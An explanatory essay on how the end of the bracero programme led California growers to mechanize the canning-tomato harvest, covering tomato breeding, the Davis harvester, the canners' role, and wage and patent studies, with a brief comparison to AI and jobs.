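# What the mechanization of California's harvests teaches about AI and jobs

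## Who picked California's crops before the machines?

In 1964, hand pickers harvested almost all of the tomatoes that California farmers grew under contract for canning, paste and sauce. By 1970, machines harvested the whole crop. Growers had lost most of their pickers when the United States ended the bracero programme on 31 December 1964. Under the programme, Mexican workers (braceros) had come to American farms on temporary contracts since 1942.

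Economists still study the episode because it bears on whether a shortage of workers leads to new machines. According to the theory of induced innovation, inventors and firms turn to labour-saving technology when workers become scarce or expensive. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, points out that a shortage can also discourage invention, because fewer workers can mean fewer users for a new tool. Which effect is stronger depends on what the technology does. A new fertiliser raises the output of the land and workers a farmer already has, so it is worth more where workers are plentiful. A tomato harvester reduces the number of people needed to bring in the crop without increasing the crop itself, so it is worth most where workers are hard to hire.

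Displacement is the loss of jobs to machines, including both jobs that people held and jobs that employers would otherwise have offered. The jobs never offered matter a lot in the tomato fields, because most braceros had returned to Mexico before the harvester spread, and the machines then did work that growers might have hired other people to do.

AI systems are now taking over some cognitive work, such as programming, writing, analysis and customer service. We can compare this with the mechanization of the tomato harvest, because we know what set that change off, how people reshaped the crop and the work to suit the machine, who paid, who lost their living and which policies helped them. Any of these may or may not have a counterpart in offices. Growers turned to machines after a change in the law took their workers away, and it is not obvious that anything similar lies behind the spread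 of AI. San links the two cases directly, arguing that if plentiful labour discourages labour-saving invention, then AI that puts people out of work makes labour cheaper and so weakens the incentive to develop the next round of AI.

### Large farms and hired crews

California's farms in 1960 were unusually large, as they had been since the nineteenth century. According to census figures compiled in *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture* (Runsten and LeVeen, 1981), farms of 1,000 acres or more held 50.8 percent of the state's cropland in 1900. The share was 1 percent in Iowa, a state of family farms, and 5 percent nationally. California's share fell to 29 percent by 1929 but rose to 45.8 percent by 1959. These farms relied on hired workers. In 1960 California had one hired worker for every 42 acres of cropland, compared with one for every 555 in Iowa.

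The size of the holdings resulted from how land changed hands after the United States took California from Mexico. American courts and officials confirmed about 8.9 million acres of Mexican-era land grants, many of them several thousand acres each, and American buyers soon acquired the most promising ones. The federal government gave the railroads almost 20 million acres. The state had 8.8 million acres to sell, and nobody enforced the limits on how much each buyer could acquire. By 1871, just 516 owners held 8.6 million acres.

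That explains how the big tracts arose but not why they lasted. In the Midwest, speculators broke up their land and sold it to settlers at a profit. Runsten and LeVeen attribute the survival of California's tracts to wages. A landowner who could hire a crew for the harvest and pay nobody for the rest of the year earned more from an acre than a family could, because a family had to live on the farm's earnings all year. Buyers bid that extra profit into the price of land, and settlers who meant to do their own farm work could not afford it. The arrangement then became hard to undo, because anyone who had bought at a price that assumed cheap labour stood to lose money if wages rose, as did the banks that had lent against the land.

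Runsten and LeVeen write this history as a conflict between classes, and they admit that the evidence on the early workforce is thin. Estimates of the Chinese share of farm labour run from 10 percent in the 1870 census to 80 percent in the debates over Chinese exclusion. The order in which groups arrived is clearer. Chinese workers moved into the fields after finishing the transcontinental railroad, and Congress barred further Chinese immigration in 1882. Japanese workers followed, perhaps 30,000 at the peak in 1909, but many soon leased or bought land and competed with the growers. Mexican and Filipino workers came in large numbers from the First World War on, and white families came from the Dust Bowl in the 1930s. Strikes became frequent in that decade, with 150 in California agriculture between 1933 and 1939. Congress left farmworkers out of the 1935 law that protected the right to form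 unions.

Farm work was still casual in 1965. A state survey found that about 742,000 people did some farm work in California that year, although hired employment averaged only about 225,000 and peaked at 380,000 in a single week.

### How the bracero programme worked

The Second World War drew the Dust Bowl migrants into the army and the factories, and growers complained of labour shortages. The United States and Mexico signed the first bracero agreement of the period in August 1942. Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in 1951 with Public Law 78, which governed it until it ended.

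A grower who wanted braceros had to show the Department of Labor that he had offered the prevailing wage and failed to find Americans. The department also had to certify that the Mexican workers would not harm Americans in similar jobs, according to *Mexican Braceros and US Farm Workers*, Philip Martin's history for the Wilson Center. Growers' associations weakened these protections by openly fixing a uniform wage for each crop and district, so they largely set the "prevailing wage" themselves.

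Bracero contracts typically ran from six weeks to six months, according to *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017). Mexico had insisted on guaranteed work and minimum standards of pay and housing. In return, the contract tied each man to a particular crop and job, and he could not look for a better employer. In Labor Notes' *The Story of a Bracero*, a former bracero remembers that recruits first needed picking experience in Mexico. His father-in-law had to work on farms in the Yaqui River Valley before he could sign up. When a contract ended, a bus took the men back to the border.

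Growers usually paid tomato pickers by the box. Runsten and LeVeen call the braceros "tremendously efficient workers" because they were young men from a very low-wage country who earned piece rates and whom the grower could send home if they fell below his standard. Many braceros noticed discrepancies in their pay, but few complained formally because a complaint often meant being sent back to Mexico, according to the notes on one surviving contract in Object of History's *Continuation of Standard Work Contract*.

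Some growers paid by the hour instead of by the piece. Romiro Solis, whose oral history Georgetown University has published, picked strawberries for an hourly wage beside local workers who were paid by the box, and his boss told him to match their pace. Runsten and LeVeen write that strawberry growers paid by the hour partly to get careful picking and partly because they could make braceros work as fast as they wanted. It seems the threat of dismissal could make workers pick quickly, much as a piece rate did.

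Even at the time, people disagreed about how badly growers treated braceros. Ernesto Galarza, research director of a farmworkers' union, alleged widespread injustice in *Strangers in Our Fields* (1956). *A Report on Strangers in Our Fields*, an official rebuttal available on DocsTeach, attributed many of his conclusions to "inadequate facts, inaccurate and misleading statements and false information."

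Admissions rose from 192,000 in 1951 to a peak of 445,000 in 1956, and the Congressional Record gives 315,846 for 1960. San puts the total for the whole programme at over four million workers, while the Wilson Center history gives between 1.5 and 2 million people. San's total is presumably higher because it counts men again for each season they came back.

Against all American farm work these numbers were modest. Braceros made up about 11 percent of the country's seasonal farm labour in 1964, on San's figures, and only about 2 percent of farms used them at all. In California they supplied roughly 30 percent of seasonal labour. But growers used them above all for the few weeks when a crop had to come in, and at those peaks some crops depended on them almost completely. Runsten and LeVeen give these shares of the peak workforce in California for 1963:

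| Crop | Braceros as a share of peak workers, 1963 |
|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 85% |
| Lemons | 72% |
| Lettuce | 69% |
| Strawberries | 67% |
| Melons | 43% |

Between 1958 and 1964, the bracero share in tomatoes never fell below 80 percent, and it reached 89 percent in the final year. Tomato growers employed 46,240 braceros at the height of the 1962 harvest, while the whole state had about 72,000 at its September peak that year.

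### A tomato harvest by hand

The canning-tomato harvest ran from July to the middle of November. In 1960 it covered 130,000 acres and yielded about 2.25 million tons. The vines of the time kept growing and setting fruit through the season, so the tomatoes in a field ripened at different times, and crews picked each field three to six times. They picked into wooden boxes that held about 50 pounds each (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010, *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California*). At that weight, the 1960 crop came to about 90 million boxes.

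Pickers worked stooped over the rows for eight to twelve hours a day when conditions allowed, each at his own pace. Hourly workers counted the boxes, loaded them and drove the trucks. Miyao and Hartsough estimate that harvesting 75 tons a day took 30 "efficient, durable workers," or two and a half tons (a hundred boxes) each. The former bracero in Labor Notes, who earned 20 cents a box, recalled that the pay was "pretty good if you could pick a hundred boxes" and called the work "a killer." Most pickers must have picked considerably fewer. Figures in the magazine Choices (2012) imply that hand harvesting took about seven hours of labour a ton, or fewer than sixty boxes per worker in a ten-hour day.

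Twenty cents a box is $8 a ton. Growers received $23.40 a ton in 1960, so if his rate was typical, picking alone cost them about a third of that. A rise in the piece rate would have quickly cut into their profits.

Growers could not change the crop on their own either. They sold almost all of it under contract to canners, most of them large private firms, and every contract specified the type of seed and set limits on quality. A grower needed the canner's consent to plant a different tomato or deliver rougher fruit.

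### Why the programme ended

Texas is part of the explanation. In October 1959 half of all braceros were working there, mostly picking cotton. But machines, which picked 8 percent of the American cotton crop in the early 1950s, picked 78 percent by 1964. Peak employment of foreign workers in cotton fell from 187,100 in 1959 to 16,200 in 1963. By September 1962 two thirds of the remaining braceros were in California, and the programme had lost much of its support elsewhere. When the Department of Labor tightened the rules, one Texas congressman said his constituents would rather have no programme at all, and the Texas senators voted against extending it.

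Runsten and LeVeen find that the numbers support this account, which they take from a 1966 study by Hawley. They are more doubtful about Bach's rival explanation, from 1978, that policy-makers ended the programme to appease organised labour, knowing that illegal immigrants would replace the braceros. California's growers fought hard to keep the programme, which they would probably not have done if they had expected illegal immigrants to fill the jobs.

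The public argument was about wages. A commission under President Truman had concluded in 1951 that braceros depressed farm pay. Truman wanted the new law to guarantee the same terms to Americans and Mexicans, but Congress set a minimum wage for braceros only. In the Senate debate of 1961, Senator McCarthy of Minnesota noted that American farmhands in Arkansas were earning 30 cents an hour, 20 cents less than growers had to pay braceros. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing Bill Governing Recruitment*, President Kennedy (1961) agreed to extend the programme, partly because of what a sudden stop would do to Mexico, but said it was "adversely affecting the wages, working conditions and employment opportunities" of American farmworkers.

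Kennedy was relying on studies, mainly the report of a commission that the Secretary of Labor had appointed in 1959. Clemens and colleagues, who later found no measurable gain in wages from ending the programme, criticize that report in detail. According to its main statistical passage, farm wages nationally had risen 14 percent between 1953 and 1958, while in three fifths of the cases examined in areas with Mexican workers, Americans' pay had stayed the same or fallen. This would be expected if braceros held wages down. But the commission did not name the areas or print the data, and it ignored the wage series that the Department of Agriculture had kept for years. The commission's only member with research training was a psychologist and lifelong eugenicist who belonged to a society whose leaders wanted to restrict Mexican immigration on racial grounds.

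The commission's conclusion could still be right. Runsten and LeVeen, who do not sympathise with the growers, also report that farm wages in California barely changed during the 1950s. The Wilson Center history cautions that studies of the programme often reflect what their authors already believe about low-skilled migration.

In March 1962, before the law expired, the government required growers to offer braceros at least the statewide average wage, which in some districts was well above the local rate. In September 1963 the House Committee on Agriculture sent *One-year extension of Mexican farm labor program* (1963) to the House with minority views attached. The programme lapsed at the end of 1964.

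The programme's opponents expected that ending it would leave growers with fewer workers to choose from and force them to raise wages, and that Americans would then take the jobs. A Berkeley sociologist told Congress that it had in effect repealed the law of supply and demand by extending the programme. Growers predicted that they would have to follow their workers to Mexico. Canning-tomato growers had some reason to take that seriously, since Del Monte and several other firms had recently set up operations there.

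## How did the tomato harvest become mechanical in five years?

Growers switched to a harvesting machine rather than follow their workers to Mexico. Machines picked 3.5 percent of California's canning tomatoes in 1964 and 98 percent in 1969. Growers could switch that fast because researchers at the University of California's Davis campus had been working on mechanical harvesting since the 1940s. The researchers spent most of their effort changing the tomato, and a workable machine came fairly late.

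### Breeding a tomato for a machine

Jack Hanna, a vegetable-crops researcher at Davis, saw the need for a machine-harvestable tomato in 1942, according to the American engineering society ASABE. The machine would harvest a field in a single pass, destroying the plants as it went. Tomatoes at the time ripened unevenly, so a single pass would have brought in many green ones with the ripe. Hanna selected for compact "determinate" vines, which set their fruit over a short period so that it ripens together.

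The fruit also had to withstand machine harvesting. Hanna would pick tomatoes at random, throw them onto the road and breed from the plants whose fruit held up, according to Soundings' *Revolution in the Tomato Industry*. Roger Garrett, who chaired the agricultural engineering department at Davis, explained in a Bill Moyers television programme that squeezing a tomato raises the pressure inside it, and the fruit splits when the skin can no longer take the stress.

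At first Hanna kept the purpose of this work largely to himself. When word got around, people doubted it was possible and worried about what it would do to farmworkers. His first release, Red Top, came out in 1948. It was a cross between a large-vined, pear-shaped tomato and a small-vined variety, and it was very vulnerable to Verticillium wilt, a fungal disease. He and a colleague needed another ten years to release varieties that resisted both Verticillium wilt and a second wilt, Fusarium.

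In 1949 Hanna showed his progress to the university's agricultural engineers and began working with Coby Lorenzen, an engineer who by his own account knew "nothing about tomatoes". The engineers designed a harvester but concluded, Runsten and LeVeen report, that Hanna would have to redesign the plant much more drastically before any machine could work. The next ten years were spent mainly on breeding.

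De la Peña (2013), in a history of the project for Boom magazine, describes how the attempts failed. Some tomatoes were so soft that they burst when the blades cut the plants. Others clung to the stem and were pulped in the shaker. Some got through the machine but then collapsed under the fruit above them in the bin. A professor who worked with Hanna and Lorenzen in those years remembered them as "kind of the laughing stock around here."

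The two men tested new plants and new prototypes together at El Centro, near the Mexican border, and Hanna recalled that they did their best thinking on the long drives back to Davis. He said he had to learn to "look at a plant mechanically." Flavour and appearance came to matter less than whether the fruit would come through the harvester whole. Lorenzen learned enough about tomatoes to make the machine gentler where Hanna could not breed a tougher plant.

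The variety that worked, VF-145, came out of research on some two thousand lines of tomato. De la Peña dates the breakthrough to 1959, and Soundings dates the release to 1961. VF-145 had a thicker skin and was nicknamed the "square tomato" for its oblong shape, which kept it from rolling back down a sloping conveyor. Food scientists at Davis also tested candidates for colour, acidity, fibre, core size and how well they stayed whole, because the tomato had to suit canners as well as the machine. VF-145 dominated the industry for more than a decade.

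Hanna's task was easier because the tomatoes were for canning rather than for sale fresh. Canneries crushed or peeled the fruit, so they could tolerate some bruising that shoppers would have rejected. The bruises also had little time to rot, since canneries processed machine-picked tomatoes within six hours of harvest, according to Soundings' *Tomatoes in the Delta, Part 1 of 2* (2019).

### How the harvester worked

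Cutting and lifting the plants was fairly easy, but getting the tomatoes off the vines without crushing them was hard. Over ten years Hanna and Lorenzen tried fifteen methods, including combing, clawing and spinning. Another Davis engineer, Steven Sluka, solved the problem in the late 1950s by borrowing the straw walkers of a grain combine. These are racks that toss the cut straw so that loose grain falls through while the straw moves to the back. Sluka's separator tossed tomato vines instead of straw. Hanna later described the finished machine, in a plant breeder's terms, as "an F-1 hybrid between a potato digger and a grain harvester."

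The commercial machine cut the plants at soil level with a blade, and a conveyor lifted them, with the fruit still attached, into the shaker. The tomatoes fell onto moving belts while the machine dropped the stripped vines back on the field. A dozen or more sorters rode along the sides and picked out green or damaged fruit, clods of earth and the occasional snake or mouse. Another conveyor carried the good tomatoes up and dropped them into large bins on a trailer that moved alongside.

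Hand pickers had decided which tomatoes were ripe while they were on the vine. The harvester collected everything, so people still had to sort the tomatoes by ripeness afterwards, on the belt. They did most of this sorting until growers adopted electronic sorters in the 1970s.

Even so, the saving in labour was large. Miyao and Hartsough estimate that a machine crew could harvest 75 tons in a ten-hour day, work that had taken 30 strong hand pickers. Huffman (2012), in *The Status of Labor-Saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting*, puts hand harvesting in the 1950s at 5.3 hours of labour a ton and the early machine at 2.9. He calls this a 60 percent reduction, but those two figures give only 45 percent. The statewide reduction was closer to 60 percent. Runsten and LeVeen's figures show harvest-season work falling 63 percent, from 0.126 weeks a ton in 1964 to 0.046 in 1970.

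The Davis team put a prototype in the field in 1959, the year debate in Congress first made clear that the bracero programme might end. On 1 September 1960 they showed an improved version to about two thousand farmers and other spectators on Les Heringer's farm near Clarksburg. A conveyor had broken the night before, and because nobody had a spare part, everyone present helped to mend it. Heringer harvested 1,200 tons with the machine that season, which is about sixteen days' work at the rate Miyao and Hartsough give. He told Moyers that they tried to pick during the day and spent the nights repairing the machine.

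He was impressed all the same, and he persuaded the Blackwelder Manufacturing Company of Rio Vista to produce the machine under licence from the university. Blackwelder had already built some of the first successful sugar-beet harvesters. It sold 25 tomato harvesters for the 1961 season, and they picked 0.5% of the crop. Engineers and horticulturists at Michigan State University had also been testing their own designs since the late 1950s, and by 1965 a California grower could choose among at least five makes. If the Davis machine had failed, growers would probably have had another within a few years, although it would still have needed a tomato like Hanna's.

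### Growing and hauling for the machine

A grower who bought a harvester also had to change how he farmed. De la Peña reports that one of the university's farm advisers said in the early years, "We are all going to have to re-learn how to grow tomatoes."

Growers had to stagger their planting dates, for example. When crews picked by hand, they returned to a field several times, so one field supplied the cannery for weeks. The machine harvested a field's whole crop at once, and Sims reported in *Tomato Planting Dates* (1965) that properly spaced planting was the only way to assure canners of an orderly flow of fruit. Staggered planting was also necessary because the machines were slow. Sims expected just over 200 machines to harvest about 20,000 acres in 1965, or roughly 100 acres each. At 75 tons a day and 20 tons to the acre, a machine harvested less than four acres a day and needed almost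 four weeks to cover its 100. If all of those acres had ripened in the same week, much of the fruit would have rotted before the harvester reached it.

Weeds became a bigger problem too. A picker could reach around them, but the harvester took in whatever it cut, and a weedy field could stop it. One of Blackwelder's advertisements featured Steve Arnaudo, a grower who had followed the official advice on irrigation, row spacing and fertilizer but still had weeds all over his field. It praised him for getting four to five loads a day anyway. Irrigation also had to be more even, since plants that got different amounts of water would not ripen together, and many growers moved to flatter land with a more reliable water supply.

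The containers changed next. The harvester filled bins that held more than 1,000 pounds, about twenty times as much as a picker's box, so growers needed forklifts to move them and canneries needed equipment to empty them. Diaz-Duran (1963) treated this equipment as necessary to finish mechanizing the harvest. His Michigan State thesis, *A Continuous Flow Bulk Box Dumper*, compared machines that tipped the bins with systems that floated the fruit out in water.

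Tomato hauling kept changing after the harvest was fully mechanical. *Tomato Harvesting, Post-Harvest Handling and Transportation* describes a later system in which nearly three quarters of the crop travelled in pairs of truck trailers carrying 26 tons, usually for about 100 miles. At the cannery, workers parked the trailers on a ramp, opened a side door and flushed the tomatoes out with water. Tomatoes at the bottom of such a load bore far more weight than they had in a picker's box, so they had to be tough enough to survive the trucks as well as the harvester.

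### Why growers needed the canners' consent

All of this required the canners' agreement, because their contracts with growers covered both the seed and the quality of the fruit. Collins and Mueller explain in a University of California bulletin on the industry that these contracts gave canners some control over the quantity and quality of their supply, where it came from, and when it reached the plant. Mechanization affected all four. A grower who planted VF-145 and bought a harvester without his canner's approval could have been left with a crop that nobody was obliged to buy.

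Canners had reason to hesitate, because machine-picked fruit arrived with more dirt and damage and needed more washing and sorting. It also came in bulk bins, which existing receiving lines could not handle, and the canneries had to change their working hours. Canners paid for much of this, while growers were the first to benefit from the cheaper harvest. As long as braceros were picking the crop by hand, canners had little to gain from being the first to accept machine-picked fruit.

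Some small independent canners were interested from the start, but Runsten and LeVeen find that the major firms gave the project little encouragement until the early 1960s. Del Monte did not begin its own research on new tomato varieties until the middle of the decade. Canners still disagreed as the programme ended. One group paid more for machine-picked tomatoes, hoping to speed up the change, and another tried to pay less. The first approach seems to have won. Carlisle-Cummins writes in *From Ketchup to California Cuisine* (2015) that processors refitted their plants and reversed their old practice of paying a premium for hand-picked fruit.

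Once the large canners had decided in favor of mechanical harvesting, some bought harvesters and leased them to their growers, and some looked for new, larger growers who would buy their own.

The sugar-beet harvest had mechanized in the same way twenty years earlier. Bainer (1969), in *Mechanization in Agriculture*, recalls that California's beet acreage fell from 170,000 to 70,000 in 1942 because growers expected a labor shortage. By 1943 they were using a crude harvester that cut the leafy tops off badly, and processors accepted the beets anyway. Machines were harvesting the entire crop by the end of the war. Bainer was dean of engineering at Davis and not a neutral observer of its work, but Runsten and LeVeen also regard the change as the processors' decision, helped by wartime price guarantees. They add that tomato growers commonly rotated their fields with beets, so many had already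 seen a rough machine succeed because buyers lowered their standards.

Ohio growers, by contrast, had access to harvesters for years and did not use them. They had smaller farms, worse weather and different varieties than California growers, and their canners mostly made juice and soup. In the late 1970s farmworkers went on strike against the growers who supplied one large processor, then tried to bring the processor into the dispute. The processor responded by changing its plant to take machine-picked tomatoes and using its contracts to make the growers mechanize. Elsewhere in the region change was slow. *An Analysis of Economic Relationships and Projected Adjustments* (Brandt and French, 1981) reports that most tomatoes in the Midwest and East were still picked by hand, more than twenty years after Michigan State began work on a harvester.

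No machine of the 1960s could go through a field several times and choose the ripe fruit, as pickers did, so breeders, growers and canners changed the task until a much cruder machine could do it. Buyers' idea of an acceptable tomato changed along with the plant. *Labor's Dwindling Harvest* (1978), a study from the California Institute for Rural Studies, describes the same pattern in fruit and vegetables generally, where a mechanical harvest also involves changes in growing, handling and processing, and often in the product itself.

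### Growers bought the machine before it worked well

Runsten and LeVeen give the share of California's canning tomatoes that machines harvested each year, along with the average yield:

| Year | Harvested by machine | Yield (tons per acre) |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.5% | 15.8 |
| 1962 | 1.3% | 18.2 |
| 1963 | 1.3% | 19.1 |
| 1964 | 3.5% | 21.0 |
| 1965 | 20% | 20.1 |
| 1966 | 70% | 19.3 |
| 1967 | 80% | 17.1 |
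| 1968 | 92% | 21.2 |
| 1969 | 98% | 21.9 |
| 1970 | 100% | 23.8 |

The biggest jump came in 1966, when growers bought 512 new harvesters, up from 158 the year before. Growers picked about two million tons by hand in 1965 and less than half that in 1966.

The machine was profitable because it made harvesting much cheaper. Runsten and LeVeen quote a saving of $5.41 to $7.47 a ton from Schmitz and Seckler's *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* (1970), after subtracting the cost of the machine and interest at 6 percent. This was 21 to 29 percent of the $25.40 a ton that growers received in 1964, and it fits ASABE's statement that the harvester cut harvesting costs by half.

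Runsten and LeVeen give two reasons for the saving: the machine went through the field once instead of three to six times, and growers paid sorters 15 to 25 cents an hour less than pickers. The single pass seems to have mattered far more. At Huffman's 2.9 hours a ton, the lower wage saved roughly 45 to 70 cents a ton, or about a tenth of the total. Nearly all the rest must have come from needing fewer hours.

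Growers were buying an unfinished machine. Bainer calls the system "somewhat imperfect at the start," and nearly all the harvesters from the first year of mass production had to go back to the workshop for repairs. Blackwelder's advertisements turned this into a selling point by featuring growers who could keep the machine running. One of them, Al Fornaciari, had harvested 4,290 tons in 36 days without a breakdown, and the advertisement credited his preventive maintenance. His tonnage was about twice the average per machine in 1965, when some 250 harvesters brought in roughly 490,000 tons.

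The tomatoes were a more serious problem than the breakdowns. Runsten and LeVeen stress that the varieties sold between 1965 and 1968 were still not tough enough and ripened too unevenly, so growers lost a large part of the crop. The yields in the table are consistent with this, falling by 19 percent between 1964 and 1967 while the machines' share of the harvest rose from almost nothing to four fifths. Weather could explain some of the drop, because yields had also moved by two or three tons from year to year in the 1950s, when all tomatoes were picked by hand.

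Growers could put up with losses on this scale because the machine saved them so much on harvesting. Suppose that harvesting a ton cost $13 by hand and half that by machine, which is roughly what the estimates above imply. At the 1966 price of $30 a ton, a grower had $17 left after a hand harvest and $23.50 after a mechanical one. He could have lost a little over a quarter of his crop to the machine and still earned as much per acre. Even this assumes that he could have hired pickers at the old cost, which he could not count on after 1964.

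Yields were back to their 1964 level by 1968, when machines were picking 92 percent of the crop. Either growers and breeders were already reducing the losses, or heavier crops were making up for them. According to Runsten and LeVeen, the problem wasn't really solved until after 1970, when there was no longer a hand harvest to return to.

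## Did the loss of bracero labour bring the machines?

Growers moved to the harvester in the five years after the braceros left. The timing suggests that they did so because they had lost their pickers, but it doesn't prove it. Davis had a working machine before 1964, growers were worried about strikes as well as labour shortages, and many machines have spread slowly for a few years and then quickly without any shock. Economists have tried to separate these causes by comparing states and crops that lost many braceros with those that lost few.

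### Two opposite effects of a shortage

The theory of induced innovation goes back at least to the economist John Hicks in 1932. Economic historians have since used it to argue that scarce labour made American technology advance faster than British technology in the nineteenth century (Habakkuk, 1962), and that high wages were a main reason the Industrial Revolution began in Britain (Allen, 2009). But a shortage of labour can also discourage invention, because it leaves fewer people to use a new tool.

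San's distinction between fertilisers and harvesters rests on a 2010 result by Daron Acemoglu. He showed that whether a labour shortage encourages the invention of a technology depends on how that technology changes the marginal product of labour, the amount that one more worker adds to output. A harvester lowers it, because an extra picker adds little in a field that a machine can clear, so a shortage of pickers should encourage people to invent harvesters.

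The answer also depends on whether we mean inventing machines or buying ones that already exist. A labour shortage could lead farmers to rush to buy existing machines without leading anyone to invent new ones. Clemens and colleagues studied farm wages and the use of existing machines, while San studied patents.

### Farm wages after 1964

The government soon declared success. Willard Wirtz, the Secretary of Labor, reported in 1966 that ending the programme had created tens of thousands of jobs for Americans. According to Clemens and colleagues, his evidence was that more Americans did seasonal farm work in California, Michigan and Texas in 1965 than in 1964. A Senate report, also from 1966, cited rising farm wages in California, Arizona and Texas, but its own figures showed similar rises in dozens of states that the end of the programme had not affected.

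Clemens and colleagues made the comparison that these reports left out. Nobody had compiled full figures on braceros by state, so they first counted them from printed records in government archives. They then measured each state's exposure by the Mexican share of its hired seasonal farm workers in 1955, years before the government began to restrict the programme. Half of the 46 states in their data had some braceros that year. In six of them, including California, Texas and Arizona, the Mexican share was above 20 percent, and these states later lost about a third of their hired seasonal labour.

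The study's method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in wages in states that relied heavily on braceros with the change in states that had few or none. Anything that raised farm pay across the country drops out of the comparison. If the loss of braceros raised wages, pay should have risen faster in California than in, say, Iowa.

The paper also estimates how much faster wages should have risen. When workers leave, each remaining worker has more equipment and land to work with and is worth more to the farmer. In the paper's model, equipment and other capital earn 54 percent of farm income, labour 39 percent, and land and materials 7 percent. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily farmers can replace one of these with another, is set at 1.6. If farmers cannot adjust at all, then for each percentage point of the workforce lost, the extra equipment per worker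 raises wages by 0.54 × 0.39/0.46 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.29 percent, and the extra land raises them by 0.07/0.46 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.1 percent. The total is roughly 0.4 percent, which comes to 12 percent in a state that lost 30 percent of its workers. If farmers can adjust their equipment to the smaller workforce but must keep farming in the same way, only the land effect remains and wages rise 3 percent.

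Wages matched neither prediction. After 1964, real farm pay rose more slowly in the states that had used braceros than in those that had not. The main estimate is that pay in a state that lost 30 percent of its workers fell by about 2.5 percent relative to pay in a state that lost none. The margin of error includes zero, but its upper limit is a rise of about 1.4 percent, and both predictions fall outside it.

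The employment result is less precise. Clemens and colleagues found no sign that more Americans took seasonal farm jobs in the exposed states. Their head-count estimate allows for at most three or four thousand extra American workers in a state that lost 30 percent of its workforce, while the average heavily exposed state lost tens of thousands of braceros. But their percentage estimate is so imprecise that American employment could have grown by a fifth without the study detecting it. Americans clearly did not replace most of the braceros, but some may have found work.

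A few economists had expected this. Jones and Christian predicted in 1965 that any rise in wages would be "almost completely nullified by an accompanying intensification of mechanization."

### Why wages can stay flat when workers leave

It seems odd that a third of the workers could leave without the rest becoming more expensive to hire. Clemens and colleagues explain this by assuming that farmers have two ways to harvest a crop and already use both.

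Suppose there are 100 acres to harvest. An acre takes ten workers by hand or four by machine, and the machine costs $60 more per acre. The machine saves six workers per acre, so it pays for itself when a worker costs more than $10. At exactly $10, growers don't mind which method they use. If 700 workers are available, growers can pick half the acres by hand and half by machine.

If 180 workers leave, growers bid against each other for pickers. But as soon as pay goes above $10, some growers find it cheaper to use a machine, and every acre they switch frees six workers for other growers. Once 30 acres have switched, there are enough workers again and pay is back at $10. The cost of the machine therefore sets the wage, and the number of workers affects only how many machines growers use. This stops being true when fewer than 400 workers are left, because every acre then has a machine and switching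 can't free any more workers.

The paper's own model lets crew size vary but works the same way. Where no machine exists, wages in the model rise until growers do better by planting another crop, and output falls.

Tomatoes fit this model only in part. Some growers were using the harvester in 1964 and most were not, as the model requires. But the machine soon proved to save growers about a quarter of the price of a ton, so they can hardly have been indifferent between the two methods. More likely, most held back because the tomatoes were not ready for machine picking and the canners had not agreed to take machine-picked fruit. By 1970 there were no hand-picked fields left to switch, so from then on a shortage of harvest workers could have pushed up pay again.

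### The 26 percent jump in tomato pay

Runsten and LeVeen report something that looks like a contradiction of all this. Pay in the California tomato harvest jumped 26 percent between 1964 and 1965, the first season without the programme. Their figures follow the average wage of tomato harvest workers and the average American farm wage, both set at 100 in 1960:

| Year | California tomato harvest | All US farm workers |
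|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 100 | 100 |
| 1964 | 104 | 113 |
| 1965 | 131 | 118 |
| 1966 | 138 | 126 |
| 1967 | 135 | 139 |
| 1968 | 155 | 150 |
| 1969 | 168 | 166 |
| 1970 | 169 | 179 |

Tomato pay led the national index for two seasons. By 1967 it had slipped below the index, and for the next nine years it was sometimes a little above and sometimes a little below. In 1976 the two stood at 293 and 292.

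Starting the comparison in 1960 makes this result look somewhat stronger, because tomato pay hardly moved during the last years of the programme while farm pay elsewhere rose 13 percent. Measured from 1964, tomato workers' pay was about 5 percent ahead of the national trend in 1967 and 9 percent ahead in 1976. They may have kept a modest gain, or they may only have caught up after falling behind in the early 1960s.

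The 1964 wage was also presumably a wage for braceros, who did most of the picking that year. The 26 percent jump in 1965 shows that growers had to offer other people more than they had paid braceros, but not that Americans who were already picking tomatoes got a raise of that size. From 1966, most of the harvest workers were sorters, whom growers paid less per hour than pickers. Some of the fall in the wage between 1966 and 1967 probably comes from this change rather than from pay cuts.

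Tomatoes were one crop among many. In 1967, Varden Fuller was surprised to find that California farm wages overall had risen at "virtually the same rate as in the nation at large" in 1965 and 1966. That agrees with Clemens and colleagues, who used state averages of farm wages and so would not have detected a brief jump in one harvest.

Growers seem to have paid more when they first lost their workers, and then to have bought machines to avoid the higher wages. They still had to find people to pick 80 percent of the crop by hand in 1965, but only 20 percent in 1967.

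### Inventing machines and buying them

The tomato harvester is good evidence that the loss of bracero labour led growers to adopt machines, but poor evidence that it led to their invention. Hanna began breeding his tomato in 1942 and the Davis engineers had a prototype in the field in 1959, so the loss of workers at the end of 1964 cannot have caused either. Runsten and LeVeen do link the invention to earlier labour shortages. Work on the machine started during the wartime shortage, then went slowly through the 1950s, when braceros were plentiful and the growers' association gave Hanna grants as small as $1,000. The association paid for a crash programme only after Congress began to debate the braceros' future in 1959.

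San's study provides broader evidence than a single machine can. It covers 16 crops that used foreign seasonal workers, whose share of the hours worked in 1964 ranged from 2 percent in tobacco to 55 percent in lettuce. San searched the full text of American patents for harvesting and mowing equipment and assigned each patent to the first of these crops it mentioned. He found 2,563 patents from 1948 to 1985, with an average of about four a year for each crop before the programme ended.

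After 1964 the number of patents hardly changed for crops that had used few foreign workers but rose sharply for the others. For every extra percentage point of foreign labour a crop had used, inventors took out 3.3 percent more patents. A crop whose foreign share was 16 points higher than another's, a typical difference in San's sample, gained nearly three extra patents a year. The effect fell to 2.3 percent a point when he gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, so some of the additional inventions were probably minor.

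The effect peaked three or four years after the programme ended and stayed at that level for at least another fifteen. San thinks it began quickly because some inventors had designs almost ready and needed only a nudge to finish or patent them. That would describe the tomato harvester well. But a backlog of such designs would have run out within a few years, so it doesn't explain why patenting stayed high for so long.

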